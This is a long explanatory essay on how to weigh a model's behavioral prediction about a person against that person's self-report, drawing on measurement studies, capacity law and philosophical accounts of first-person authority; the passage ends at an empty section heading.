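# When a model's prediction of a person contradicts what the person says

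## How a prediction and a self-report come to disagree

Companies, clinics and public agencies use computer models to estimate things people can also report themselves, such as whether they are depressed, how old they are, whether they will repay a loan, or what they would like to watch. The models use records of behavior such as messages, purchases, payments and clicks. Sometimes the estimate contradicts what the person says, and someone has to resolve the disagreement. This might be a doctor looking at a risk score, a lender, a platform that must keep children out, or the person who received a rating that doesn't match how they see themselves.

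The same model may predict someone's age well and her mood very badly, so a particular dispute seldom requires deciding whether models or people are right in general. A popular view is that models will soon be right in every such dispute. Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, collected statements of this view from technologists and journalists, including Ray Kurzweil's forecast that Google would know its users better than their partners do, and perhaps better than they know themselves. Razinsky rejects the comparison, arguing that self-understanding grows out of a person's concern with their own life and that even an accurate prediction is a different kind of thing.

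### The terms

A self-report is what a person says about themselves in conversation, on a form or in a questionnaire. A behavioral prediction is a model's estimate of a fact about a person, based on records of what that person and others have done. The fact can be about the present as well as the future. For example, a program might predict a user's current age from their viewing habits.

Checking the accuracy of a prediction or a self-report requires a criterion, which is an independent standard to compare it with. A birth certificate works for age, and a lender's records work for repayment once the loan has ended. Psychological traits have no comparable record. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the term "unobservable theoretical constructs" for things like socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers infer these from something observable, such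 as income, and the inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Anxiety, as a trait, is also an unobservable construct.

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when someone repeats it. Validity is how well it measures what its users want it to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy every morning is reliable but has poor validity. Both terms apply to self-reports as much as to models.

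### Building a predictive model

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe prediction as learning patterns from a sample of a population and applying them to individuals in that population. A model's builder gathers records of many people whose outcomes are known, and a program searches for a rule that links the records to the outcomes. The builder then applies the rule to a new person whose outcome nobody has recorded.

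Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, followed these steps with 766 adults who donated their ChatGPT conversations and filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. A program fitted weights to features of the participants' language to predict a score of 10 or more, the threshold for moderate symptoms, which 195 of them reached. The researchers then tested the resulting rule on participants whose data had not been used to fit it.

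The finding from such work is about groups. People who write in this way score above the threshold more often than people who do not. The criterion here was also a self-report. Whenever the model's prediction contradicts the questionnaire, the scoring counts the prediction as wrong, so these data could not show that the model was more accurate than the questionnaire. Its predictions can be evidence only against what a person says elsewhere.

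### An invented case and five explanations

Marta says she is at ease around other people, but a model that has processed two years of her messages rates her as socially anxious. Suppose its builders trained it on people who had completed the Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN), which has 17 items on fear, avoidance and bodily symptoms in the past seven days and is scored from 0 to 68. "Socially anxious" then means the model predicts a SPIN score above a cut-off, say 25, the figure researchers use for the German population.

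A real study comes fairly close to this. In *GPT-4 shows potential for identifying social anxiety from clinical interview data*, Ohse, Hadžić and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the transcripts of interviews with 51 German adults. Its estimates of their SPIN scores correlated at 0.79 with the scores from the participants' own answers. But the interviewers had asked directly about anxiety in social situations, so GPT-4 could use people's descriptions of their own fears. Marta's model has only what she wrote for other purposes, so there is no reason to expect it to do as well.

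Marta's self-report and the model's prediction could disagree for five reasons, and more than one may apply. They may be answers to different questions, Marta may be mistaken, she may be misleading her listener, the model may be wrong, or there may be no settled fact yet.

A prediction and a self-report can disagree because they answer different questions. In *Knowing Others and Being Known*, the psychologist Vazire describes a woman called Laura who says she is shy, though her friends say she is not. Vazire suggests that Laura most likely enjoys company and talks a fair amount but feels anxious while she does it. She is describing her feelings, while her friends are describing her behavior. Marta may be the reverse case, someone who feels comfortable in a crowded room but writes cautiously. Or she may be summing up ten years among friends when she says she is "at ease", while the score refers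 to a single week.

Gaps like this are common. Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report average correlations between 0 and 0.20 when researchers measure self-control, empathy or risk preference by both questionnaire and laboratory task. The correlations are low partly because many of the tasks have low reliability, and partly because a task tends to capture the best a person can do in an odd, tightly structured situation, while a questionnaire captures how they think they usually behave. A long archive of messages is a richer record than a laboratory task, so these figures may not apply to Marta's model, but there too a prediction and a self-report can measure different things under the same name.

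In a closer parallel from speech, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on outside listeners' ratings of emotion and tested them on unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the audio model's predictions of how calm or excited the speakers were scored 0.48 against outside listeners' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. On how negative or positive the speakers felt, most of the models scored roughly 0.3, though one language model reached as high as 0.8 when the content mattered a great deal to the speaker. A model can thus predict fairly well how someone comes across and be nearly useless at predicting how she feels, particularly if most of her messages are about everyday matters.

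An easy check is to have Marta fill in the SPIN, the questionnaire whose score the model predicted. If she scores 31 and still calls herself at ease, her score matches the model's prediction, and the remaining disagreement is about what "at ease" means.

Marta may be sincere but wrong about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised 2026) describes Kate, who believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate's error came from deferring to an expert, and Marta could make the same mistake by deferring to a model's confident rating. If Marta changes her account after seeing the rating, her agreement is only weak evidence that the rating is right.

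Marta is more likely to be mistaken if independent observations contradict her. Vazire's laboratory compared self-reports with staged tests, such as a two-minute speech about one's own body, and with sound sampled by a small recorder during people's days. For Marta, the equivalent would be friends who separately recall that she leaves every party within the hour, and a diary that surprises her. Bodily signs are less helpful. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, an experiment with simulated heights, found no correlation between the fear people reported and their physiological responses. A racing heart would show that Marta was aroused, but not whether she was afraid.

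Marta may know that company frightens her and give a misleading answer to hide it. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, men more often and by more, probably on purpose. People have stronger reasons to conceal social anxiety than height; Ohse and colleagues note that shame and stigma are the main barriers to seeking treatment for it. A motive alone is weak evidence that someone is misleading others, since every job applicant has one, including those who are calm around people. An answer that changes with the audience is stronger evidence. If Marta tells an employer that she loves meeting people and tells her sister that she dreads it, she is probably misleading the employer, since a mistaken person would tend to give both the same account.

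**The model may be wrong.** The best rule that Sehgal and colleagues found scored 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of high scorers above low ones. About 34 percent of the people it flagged had a high questionnaire score, compared with 25 percent of the whole sample, and it missed half of the high scorers. The researchers judged it too weak for screening. By contrast, *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports 0.95 on the same scale for a model that detects expressions of anxiety in Reddit posts. The two studies cover different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap probably arises because recognizing an anxious post is much easier than predicting from someone's ordinary writing how they would answer a clinical questionnaire.

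So a high advertised accuracy means little until one knows what the builders scored the model against. Evidence that the model is wrong about Marta would be a poor record on people like her, or private information, meaning a relevant fact she knows that isn't in the data. For example, she may be writing in her third language and apologizing for her grammar, or half the messages may have gone to a frightened relative she was trying to soothe.

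**There may be no settled fact yet.** Some philosophers hold that believing and intending are things people do, so a person does not learn of them simply by observing herself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Marta has not decided whether to go to a wedding in June, she has no intention for her or the model to be right about until she makes up her mind. This explanation fits her ease in company less well, though it could apply if she moved to a new city last month and has no settled habits there. If it does apply, we would expect her to hesitate when pressed and her answers to shift from week to week. An unreliable questionnaire also produces shifting answers, but the SPIN is fairly stable on repetition, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89, so large swings in her scores would suggest that the cause lies with her.

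### What to believe and who may decide

Suppose the evidence shows that the model is right and Marta is socially anxious. That still doesn't give anyone the right to enroll her in therapy. Decision authority is the right to settle what is done, and a person can have it even when mistaken. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher Estlund (2009) calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund holds that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

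In one English case, a patient's own view of his chances contradicted a prediction made by a surgeon rather than a model. In 1993 a 68-year-old patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, developed gangrene in his right foot. According to The Independent's *Law Report*, his doctors put his chance of survival without amputation at no better than 15 percent. The patient, whom the court called C, refused the amputation. He had schizophrenia, and Wheeler (2023) records in *Capacity* that he had a delusion of an international medical career in which he had never lost a patient. He was confident that he would live. He accepted lesser surgery and survived. When the hospital would not promise not to amputate in future, he went to court and won.

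The judge asked whether C's illness kept him from understanding the nature, purpose and effects of the amputation, and found that nobody had established that it did. He did not ask whether C or the surgeon was the better forecaster. C's survival does not prove the surgeon wrong, since about one patient in seven survives at those odds. It was reasonable to believe the surgeon about the foot and still hold that the decision was C's.

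In England, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* has since put the point in statute. It presumes that a person has capacity and bars anyone from inferring incapacity merely from an unwise decision. Beliefs still matter when they affect capacity. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026) describes LE, a woman with schizophrenia who thought the gangrene in her fingers and toes was dirt that would wash off. She lacked capacity under the Act, and the court allowed the surgery.

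People may also decline to act on a self-report that is correct. For example, a shopkeeper may refuse to sell wine to a nineteen-year-old who has no identification, even though she is right about her age.

### Kinds of claim

How far a self-report deserves belief depends heavily on what it is about. Six kinds of claim come up in these disputes.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could serve as a criterion |
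|---|---|---|
| Public fact | "I am nineteen." | A document or a witness |
| Present feeling | "I am calm." | Little beyond the person's own sincere word |
| Attitude | "I trust my mother." | The person's word, with how they reason and act over time |
| Standing trait | "I am at ease in company." | Conduct sampled over weeks, and people who know them well |
| Future act | "I will repay the loan." | The event, when it comes |
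| Value | "Privacy matters more to me than price." | Disputed: considered judgment, choices, or both |

First-person authority is the presumption that a person's sincere statement about their own present mind is true. It covers feelings and attitudes, but not facts such as a date of birth. It is hard to assess feelings without relying on what people say about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a brain scan for pain depends on earlier studies that matched scans to what people said they felt.

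Vazire found that self-reports were more accurate than reports from friends and family for traits that are hard to see, such as anxiety, and less accurate for highly desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence. The two were equally accurate for talkativeness. Values are the hardest to score because recorded behavior may not express them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) observe that recommender systems are meant to identify preferences by predicting clicks, but people can click mindlessly.

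A self-report can also combine a statement of intention with a prediction, as in "I'm going to stop smoking." It is hard to contradict the speaker about the intention, but a model with records of ten thousand other smokers may better predict whether the speaker will stop.

### The order of examination

It is best to first establish what kind of claim the person is making, what period and situations it covers, and whether the model's output refers to the same thing. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* shows why this comes before looking for error. A parent and a teacher may disagree about a child's hyperactivity because the child behaves differently at home and at school, and treating the disagreement as noise discards that information. The next step is to ask whether there is a settled fact and what criterion could reveal it.

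The two accounts are worth examining only after that, each on its own record. For the self-report, the examiner checks whether the person is in a position to know the answer and whether they have a reason to slant it. For the model, the examiner checks what its builders scored it against and how accurate it is for similar people. The examiner should set the contradiction aside during this step, because starting from it tends to make them count it against whichever account they already trusted less. They can then weigh the two accounts against each other, calculating how much the prevalence of the condition affects the comparison.

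The question of who may decide is separate from this sequence and often worth asking early. If the decision is Marta's and she has the capacity to make it, the people around her may never need to find out whether the model was right.

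## Which claims about themselves people have special authority over

If Marta says her tooth hurts, hardly anyone asks for proof, but if she says she is the most patient person in her office, her colleagues feel free to disagree. People presume that some of a speaker's claims about herself are true and treat the rest as one piece of evidence among several. Which claims get that presumption affects how good a behavioral prediction must be before anyone should believe it over her. Philosophers disagree about which claims should get it, mostly because they disagree about how people know their own minds.

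### How far the presumption reaches

Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, separates three ideas that writers on the subject often confuse. Epistemic privilege means that a person's beliefs about her own mind are more likely to be knowledge than her beliefs about other minds. Peculiar method means that she forms them in a way open only to her. Authority concerns what she says, and means that her statements about her own mind carry a weight that her statements about other people's minds lack. Any of the three could hold without the others. For example, introspection might be open only to her and still be unreliable.

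An accurate model challenges epistemic privilege most directly, because it would show that an outside estimate can be more accurate than the person's own. That would not settle whether listeners should stop taking the person's word.

As Doyle states it, the presumption covers current, conscious mental states, so it applies when someone says "I'm nervous" at a party. It mostly doesn't apply to "I am at ease in company," because Marta has to remember and compare many occasions to say that, much as her friends would. A claim about a motive, such as "I left because I was tired," is partly a claim about what caused an action, and psychologists have found that people can be confident and wrong about such causes.

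Under Doyle's rule, overriding the presumption requires both evidence that the statement is false and evidence for an explanation of how the speaker went wrong. If someone says that Tom is upset because the Houston Astros lost, a listener who knows that Tom doesn't follow baseball can reject the report without knowing how the speaker came to make it. But suppose a friend who never drinks coffee says she wants a cup. Her history is evidence against this, but Doyle holds that the listener should still believe her unless there is reason to think that she is, for example, trying to fit in, drunk or deceiving herself.

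A risk score on its own satisfies only the first part of this rule. If a model rates Marta as anxious when she says she is calm, the rating is some evidence that she is wrong, but it doesn't explain why she would be. Under Doyle's rule, a listener should keep believing her until there is also a reason to think she would be wrong, such as her wanting to impress a job interviewer in the room.

Barz (2023), in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, doubts that anyone can state the presumption in a form that is both true and specific to self-reports. If people may believe any speaker they have no reason to doubt, the presumption applies equally to a stranger's remark that the train is late. If listeners instead need supporting evidence before believing anyone, many self-reports lose the presumption, because often there is nothing to go on but the speaker's word.

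Doyle designed the demand for an explanation to escape this dilemma, and Barz tests it on a professor called Ralph. Ralph says he believes that men and women are equally intelligent, but he treats women as if they were less intelligent. He may be lying to keep his colleagues' respect, or he may be fooling himself to protect his self-image. Because the evidence supports both explanations equally, Doyle's rule would require observers to take Ralph at his word, which Barz finds counterintuitive. If observers needed only evidence that *some* explanation exists, the rule would be empty, because every false statement has some cause.

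There may be an intermediate reading, on which the rule would require evidence for a short list of specific explanations but wouldn't require anyone to choose among them. Ralph's observers have such evidence because they know what he would lose by being honest about his views. Showing that a statement is false would not be enough, since "lying or mistaken" covers every false statement anyone makes. A prediction about Marta would still fail the test without further evidence.

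Barz also rejects the philosopher Benjamin Winokur's proposal that the difference is one of degree. Winokur suggests that a listener has more justification for believing Susan when she reports her own toothache than for believing Peggy's report that Susan has one. Barz replies that the same additional evidence (groaning, a decayed tooth, a brain scan) would bring the listener to full justification in both cases, so the listener must have had equal justification at the start. That doesn't follow, because evidence this strong could fully justify believing either report even if Susan's gave the listener more justification to begin with.

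If Barz is right, what Marta says about her own mind is still testimony and still counts, but a good enough prediction could outweigh it.

### Direct awareness of sensations

Acquaintance theorists, including Descartes and Bertrand Russell, think that people are directly aware of their own sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with inferring that it rained last night from wet pavement, which a street cleaner might have caused. On the acquaintance view, a person doesn't infer that she is in pain from evidence that could mislead her in this way. Many philosophers add that a pain is just the way it feels, so there is no separate pain for the feeling to misrepresent.

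William James raised the main difficulty in 1884. To say "this is pain," a person has to categorize the feeling, and she can get that wrong. A patient braced for the dentist's drill might cry out at a jet of cold water and then admit that it was only cold. Some defenders of this authority answer that attention lets her pick out the feeling as "this quality," whatever its name. That may protect her private thought, but a machine's estimate contradicts words such as "burning" or "seven out of ten," and she has to categorize the feeling to use them.

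If a camera system scores a patient's face as free of pain and she says that it hurts, her acquaintance with her own sensations is a strong reason to believe her, provided she is sincere. A little doubt remains about whether "hurts" is the right word. The acquaintance account gives less support to claims about beliefs, although some philosophers argue that thoughts have a distinctive feel too. It gives no support to claims about traits and motives, because nobody feels her own generosity the way she feels an itch, and noticing that she is bored at a party is different from noticing that boredom made her leave.

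### The inner scanner

John Locke compared self-awareness to the senses. David Armstrong, who held that the mind is the brain, proposed that the brain scans its own mental states and produces beliefs about them. This view is appealing partly because it lets one theory of knowledge cover both minds and everything else. On this view, the scanner is as reliable as eyesight and can also fail. Armstrong allowed that one person's scanner could in principle be connected to another person's mind.

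If he is right, a machine that detects mental states is a second instrument alongside the person's own. When the two disagree about a pain or a belief, either could be wrong, so it makes sense to compare how accurate each has been. A model that works from typing speed starts at a large disadvantage to a mechanism with direct access to the state. Traits and past motives are difficult for both instruments, because a scan of someone's present states wouldn't reveal a pattern spread over years or the cause of something she did in March.

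The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker objected that if we knew our own minds through an inner sense, a perfectly rational person could lack that sense, as some people lack sight. She would feel pain and take aspirin, but would have to infer from taking the aspirin that she was in pain. Shoemaker thought that no rational creature could be "self-blind" in this way. Amy Kind replied that even if rational creatures must have self-awareness, they could still get it from an inner scanner. That seems right, and it means inner-sense theorists can still say that the scanner is sometimes wrong.

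### Working oneself out

In 1949, Gilbert Ryle thought people know themselves in broadly the way they know others. The main difference is that each person is always present to observe her own behavior and can also listen to her own silent monologue. Peter Carruthers has since proposed that a single "mindreading" system, which evolved for understanding other people, also interprets a person's own inner speech, sensations and situation.

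The argument for this view starts from the claim that attitudes are partly dispositions. Wanting lemonade, for example, partly means being disposed to go to the refrigerator when you think there is some inside. Introspection at a single moment doesn't seem able to reveal a disposition like that. In an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor, a woman named Katherine stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another." The words could express a real longing or an idle daydream. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child.

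On Carruthers's account, a model that contradicted Katherine would be offering a rival interpretation based on different evidence. It might have two years of her searches for schools and apartments, many of which she has forgotten, but it would have no record of how she felt when she imagined the baby. Either Katherine or the model could be right. The same is true of a disagreement about Marta's ease in company or her reason for leaving a party. This account gives a machine a better chance than any other account does of being right about an attitude or a motive when a sincere speaker disagrees. Even on this account, pain is an exception, because Carruthers treats raw sensory data as the input to the interpreting system, so a person can recognize a sensation without interpreting anything.

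Critics say that someone who had to infer her own beliefs from evidence would be alienated from them. This objection is convincing for considered opinions, such as an engineer's view that a bridge is unsafe, but less so for Katherine, who plainly has something to work out. Winokur (2022) describes a continuing dispute between philosophers, such as Carruthers, who deny that people have privileged knowledge of their own beliefs, and others who defend the idea and interpret the psychological evidence differently.

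Lynch (2021), in *Being self-deceived about one's own mental state*, sets out a puzzle. People deceive themselves by mishandling evidence, so it is hard to see how they could deceive themselves about a state they know without evidence. Interpretation also helps here, because if people partly infer their desires and motives, they have evidence to mishandle. A model with a complete record of someone's conduct might then catch an error that she has a reason not to notice.

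### Making up one's mind

Agentialists are philosophers who hold that believing and intending are things people do. Many start from Gareth Evans's observation that a person asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers armies and treaties, rather than searching her memory for signs of what she believes. Richard Moran argues that she is entitled to answer this way because nobody could reason without assuming that reasons shape their attitudes, and so people have a right to that assumption. He concludes that someone who has weighed the reasons may report her conclusion as her belief.

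Suppose a model trained on Marta's messages predicts that she distrusts her mother. Marta thinks it over, finds that her mother has kept every promise that mattered, and says, "I trust her." For an agentialist, Marta has taken a position that she can defend and that others can hold her to. The model may still be right that she will keep checking whatever her mother tells her. Marta's sister might do well to consult the model about how Marta will behave at the next family crisis, but she should ask Marta what her position is.

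Nishi Shah and David Velleman observed that considering a question can create a new belief instead of revealing the old one. Marta's answer may therefore be right about what she believes now but a poor guide to what she believed at breakfast. If the dispute is about that earlier belief, the model's records could be better evidence than her answer.

Agentialists also have to explain how control over an attitude amounts to knowledge of it. People usually know something because their belief depends on the facts, as when someone knows where her dog is because she can see it. Agentialists emphasize the reverse, that a person's attitude depends on her judgment.

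Victoria McGeer offers a less demanding version, in which someone who says she wants to go to the beach commits herself to acting accordingly and has the power to make her words true. In *The moral development of first-person authority*, McGeer argues that Moran's ideal of rational autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a well-functioning agent, and that it suits human beings badly. On McGeer's view, a person whose conduct doesn't match her words can change how she acts. If Marta learns from a model that she interrogates her mother on every call, she can stop, which makes her claim to trust her mother more credible.

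People have special authority over some claims about themselves because they decide or commit to what those claims describe. This doesn't explain authority over claims about pain, since nobody decides to have a toothache. It applies to traits only where they depend on commitments, as honesty may. It also applies to some motives but not others. A person who is saving money for a trip can say with authority what she is saving for, but why she snapped at a colleague last month is mostly a question about past causes.

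### Expression and social practice

Expressivists compare saying "I'm in pain" to wincing, because both come directly from the pain, without observation or judgment in between. Dorit Bar-On uses this comparison to explain why it would be odd to answer "I'm so happy!" by asking whether the speaker has identified the feeling correctly. The speaker didn't have to identify a feeling before making the statement, so a listener can't fault her for identifying it carelessly.

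Critics point out that a dog's moan also comes straight from its pain, yet few people credit the dog with self-knowledge. Expressivism also has a more practical limit, because many self-reports that conflict with a model's prediction aren't spontaneous. When Marta fills in the SPIN, she remembers, compares and chooses a number. Expressivism supports the authority of "ouch" and "I'm so happy!" much better than that of a score on such a form. It gives some support to sudden remarks about beliefs and wants, but almost none to considered verdicts on one's character or past motives.

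A related view, which some philosophers find in Wittgenstein, is that this authority comes from social rules. If someone says "I believe it's raining" and a listener replies "no, you don't," the listener has normally misunderstood how such conversations work. On this view, a machine's prediction that contradicts a sincere report of pain does not count as a correction, because people have never given anyone the authority to correct such reports, though they could decide to.

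### The brain reader

In "Is Introspective Knowledge Incorrigible?" (1963), Armstrong imagined a brain technician with a well-tested theory of which brain states go with which experiences. A person sincerely reports how a color looks to her, but the technician's instruments detect the brain state that goes with a different experience. Armstrong argued that the technician could have good evidence that the person was mistaken about how the color looked to her.

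In "The Compleat Autocerebroscopist" (1966), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a person who watches a readout of his own brain while reporting the colors he experiences. The readout contradicts his report. Meehl allowed that the report might be wrong, even though the subject seems to have no room for doubt about his own experience. A breakdown in the link between experience and words could make him use the wrong word for the color he was experiencing.

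Richard Rorty argued in "Incorrigibility as the Mark of the Mental" (1970) that reports of thoughts and sensations are incorrigible because people accept no procedure for overruling them. The reports could lose that status if brain-reading devices acquired an excellent record and people came to accept their output over sincere reports. Rorty thought that incorrigibility was what set the mental apart from the physical, so he accepted that the category of the mental would then lapse too. He thought reports of beliefs and desires had never been fully protected, because later conduct could already overturn them.

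Rorty explains how people could lose this authority more clearly than he explains when they should. People might start deferring to a machine's rating because their insurer uses it, whether or not it is accurate. Deferring would be justified only if the machine had been shown to be accurate, and that is hard to show for sensations because brain scans for pain themselves depend on people's reports.

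The philosopher Alvin Goldman called the general difficulty the problem of calibration. Researchers have to check introspection partly by using introspection, looking for internal coherence and agreement with other sources. Thermometer makers first checked their instruments against how warm things felt, and people now trust thermometers over their own skin. But temperature is something apart from the feeling of warmth. If a pain is nothing apart from how it feels, the comparison doesn't justify Armstrong's technician in overruling the patient. The technician could show that her report was out of line with thousands of others, which is a reason to ask her again but a weak reason to tell her that she feels nothing.

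*Brainreading of perceptual experiences* claims that brain imaging has made the thought experiment real, and asks whether the person or the scientist has more authority when they disagree. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, argue that nobody can say how close the technology is without first settling what would count as reading a mind. In most real disputes, the model has no brain data, so its evidence about the person's mental state is less direct than that of Armstrong's technician.

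### Could AI become an authority on people's minds?

*Listening to algorithms* (Doyle, 2024) starts from the thought that there is something out of place about letting AI take over an inquiry into one's own mind. The paper compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law, where a person may also feel entitled to be treated as an exception, and concludes that agentialism can justify this feeling.

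Agentialism would fairly easily explain why people have special authority over claims about their own beliefs. Suppose that 80 percent of people who write like Marta distrust their mothers. Applying that figure to her treats distrust as something that happens to people of her type. But if it is up to her to decide whether to trust her mother by weighing reasons, she can become an exception by deciding to trust her.

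People might dislike such systems because the systems are inaccurate or unfamiliar, which would support no particular theory of self-knowledge. Their unease would be better evidence for agentialism if it persisted even with a system that had never been wrong, and if it were weaker for states that nobody chooses. If people are just as affronted when a machine contradicts them about a pain, agentialism can't be the whole explanation.

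The unease also arises when the judgment comes from a person instead of a machine. *Deferring to Others about One's Own Mind* (2019), also by Doyle, argues that learning one's own attitudes by trusting another person is in some way suboptimal. On this account, first-person knowledge involves both knowing the attitude and finding it intelligible from one's own point of view. If Kate's therapist had been right about her, Kate would have gained a true belief about herself but might still have seen no reason for the distrust.

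The debate has since turned to whether AI could hold authority of its own. Doyle's "Might Technology Undermine First-Person Authority?" appeared in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*. Ning Fan responded there in 2025 with "Why AI is not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds," and Doyle's reply, "Don't Take their Word for it," is forthcoming. An epistemic authority, in the usual sense, is a source so much better informed about a subject that others have reason to adopt its view in place of their own, as most patients do with a diagnosis.

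For an AI to have more authority than a person about her own mind, it would have to be right more often than she is, and someone would have to be able to show it. This is more feasible for beliefs than for pains. Researchers could compare what people said they believed, and what the system predicted, with how those people reasoned and acted over the following year. Some of them might change their minds during that year, but that is more a reason to design the study carefully than an objection in principle. Researchers couldn't test reports of headaches this way, because no later event would show whether the person had been in pain.

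The person would also need to gain something from deferring. A patient who accepts a diagnosis of anemia has learned what she wanted to know. If Marta accepts a verdict that she distrusts her mother, she learns something about how she tends to react, but not whether distrust is warranted, which she needs to know to decide what to think. The verdict could still help her, perhaps by prompting her to revisit memories she had been avoiding.

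Even a system that met both conditions might leave first-person authority in place. Doyle's 2021 paper holds that even if people were very often irrational about their own attitudes, they would still have authority whenever they spoke their minds, though listeners would find it defeated more often. An accurate machine could have the same effect, particularly if it identified why people go wrong as well as when. For example, a system that could show that Marta understates her fear whenever her employer is listening would satisfy both parts of Doyle's rule for those occasions, but would give no reason to doubt what she tells her sister. Doyle also lists an unfinished paper, "First-Person Authority is Not Epistemic Authority," whose title distinguishes the standing of a speaker's words from who is better informed.

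### How the accounts compare

iHub's *Do algorithms know better?* (2024), the outline of a Dutch research project, describes the liberal idea that individuals "know best" as under pressure from algorithms. The pressure is much greater for some claims than for others. It is also possible that no single account is right about all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the accounts often aim to explain different mental states, so a person might know her pains by acquaintance, her opinions by making up her mind, and her deeper wishes by interpretation.

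Someone settling a dispute therefore doesn't have to choose one theory for every case. Four of the five accounts support a sincere report of pain, and the fifth, agentialism, doesn't undermine it. None of them gives a person much special authority over her standing traits. The accounts disagree mainly about beliefs and other attitudes. In those cases, it helps to ask whether the dispute is about the attitude the person now holds or about how she has been inclined to act. The table rates a sincere speaker's authority.

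| Account | Present sensation: "This hurts" | Belief or other attitude: "I trust my mother" | Standing trait: "I am at ease in company" | Motive: "I left because I was tired" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | Very strong, apart from the choice of word | Weak, unless thoughts have a feel of their own | None | None |
| Inner sense | Strong, but a better instrument could correct it | Strong, but a better instrument could correct it | Weak | Weak for past acts |
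| Self-interpretation | Strong | Moderate; depends on her evidence | Weak to moderate; depends on her evidence | Weak to moderate; depends on her evidence |
| Agentialism | No support either way | Strong for what she now holds, weaker for the past | Weak, except where the trait rests on commitments | Strong for a reason she is acting on now, weak for past causes |
| Expression and social practice | Strong while the practice lasts | Strong for spontaneous remarks, weaker for considered answers | Weak | Weak |

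## Checking the self-report

A person can have strong authority over a kind of claim and still get one instance wrong, and listeners can't assume that every speaker is sincere. Anyone checking Marta's statement that she is at ease in company has to consider whether she has any way of knowing the answer, whether she misremembered or misread the question, and whether she has a reason to mislead.

Self-reports can fail in several ways, each with different signs. A person who cannot know the answer often gives a fluent one anyway, and it resembles what a stranger would guess about someone in her position. If she misremembers, her answer conflicts with records from the time. If she has misread the question, her answer changes when someone rewords it. A misleading answer tends to change with the audience and with what she stands to gain.

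### Causes people cannot observe

The best-known evidence that people sometimes cannot know the truth about themselves concerns the causes of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which an interviewer asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

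In another of their studies, 81 male students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pair made them more likely to say "Tide." Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

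People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In one study, 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some in a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86 percent of those who read it said that it increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted almost the same effects. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people answer such questions from general theories about what usually causes what, and that their answers are right when those theories happen to be right.

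The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they were afraid of looking silly. The researchers also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would matter were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Critics have since objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies.

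According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson accepted in 2002 that the results apply only to unconscious sources of decisions, and that people "have privileged access to the actual causes" when the conscious self causes a response. The studies also don't cast doubt on reports of present states, so a shopper may be right that she likes the stockings even if she is wrong about why.

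### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows a pattern across a group but cannot show which shoppers chose a pair because of its position. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a false explanation. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

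Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 switches at the time. Including those they reported in interviews afterward, they caught no more than 26 percent, and they did no better when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found the explanations for switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, so not every explanation was invented.

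Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews confirmed people had missed the switch and weren't just afraid to mention it. The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that people sampling jam and tea detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jam changed from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit.

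Both experiments involved quick choices with nothing at stake, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches if asked to look for them. The results therefore don't show that someone would defend a career she had never chosen. They are more useful for judging explanations. If Marta gives a detailed and confident reason for preferring small dinners to large parties, the detail and confidence are weak evidence that it is her real reason. Her confidence that she would notice such a mistake is also weak evidence, because 84 percent of the participants who missed every switch believed they would have noticed one.

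### Misremembering and misreading

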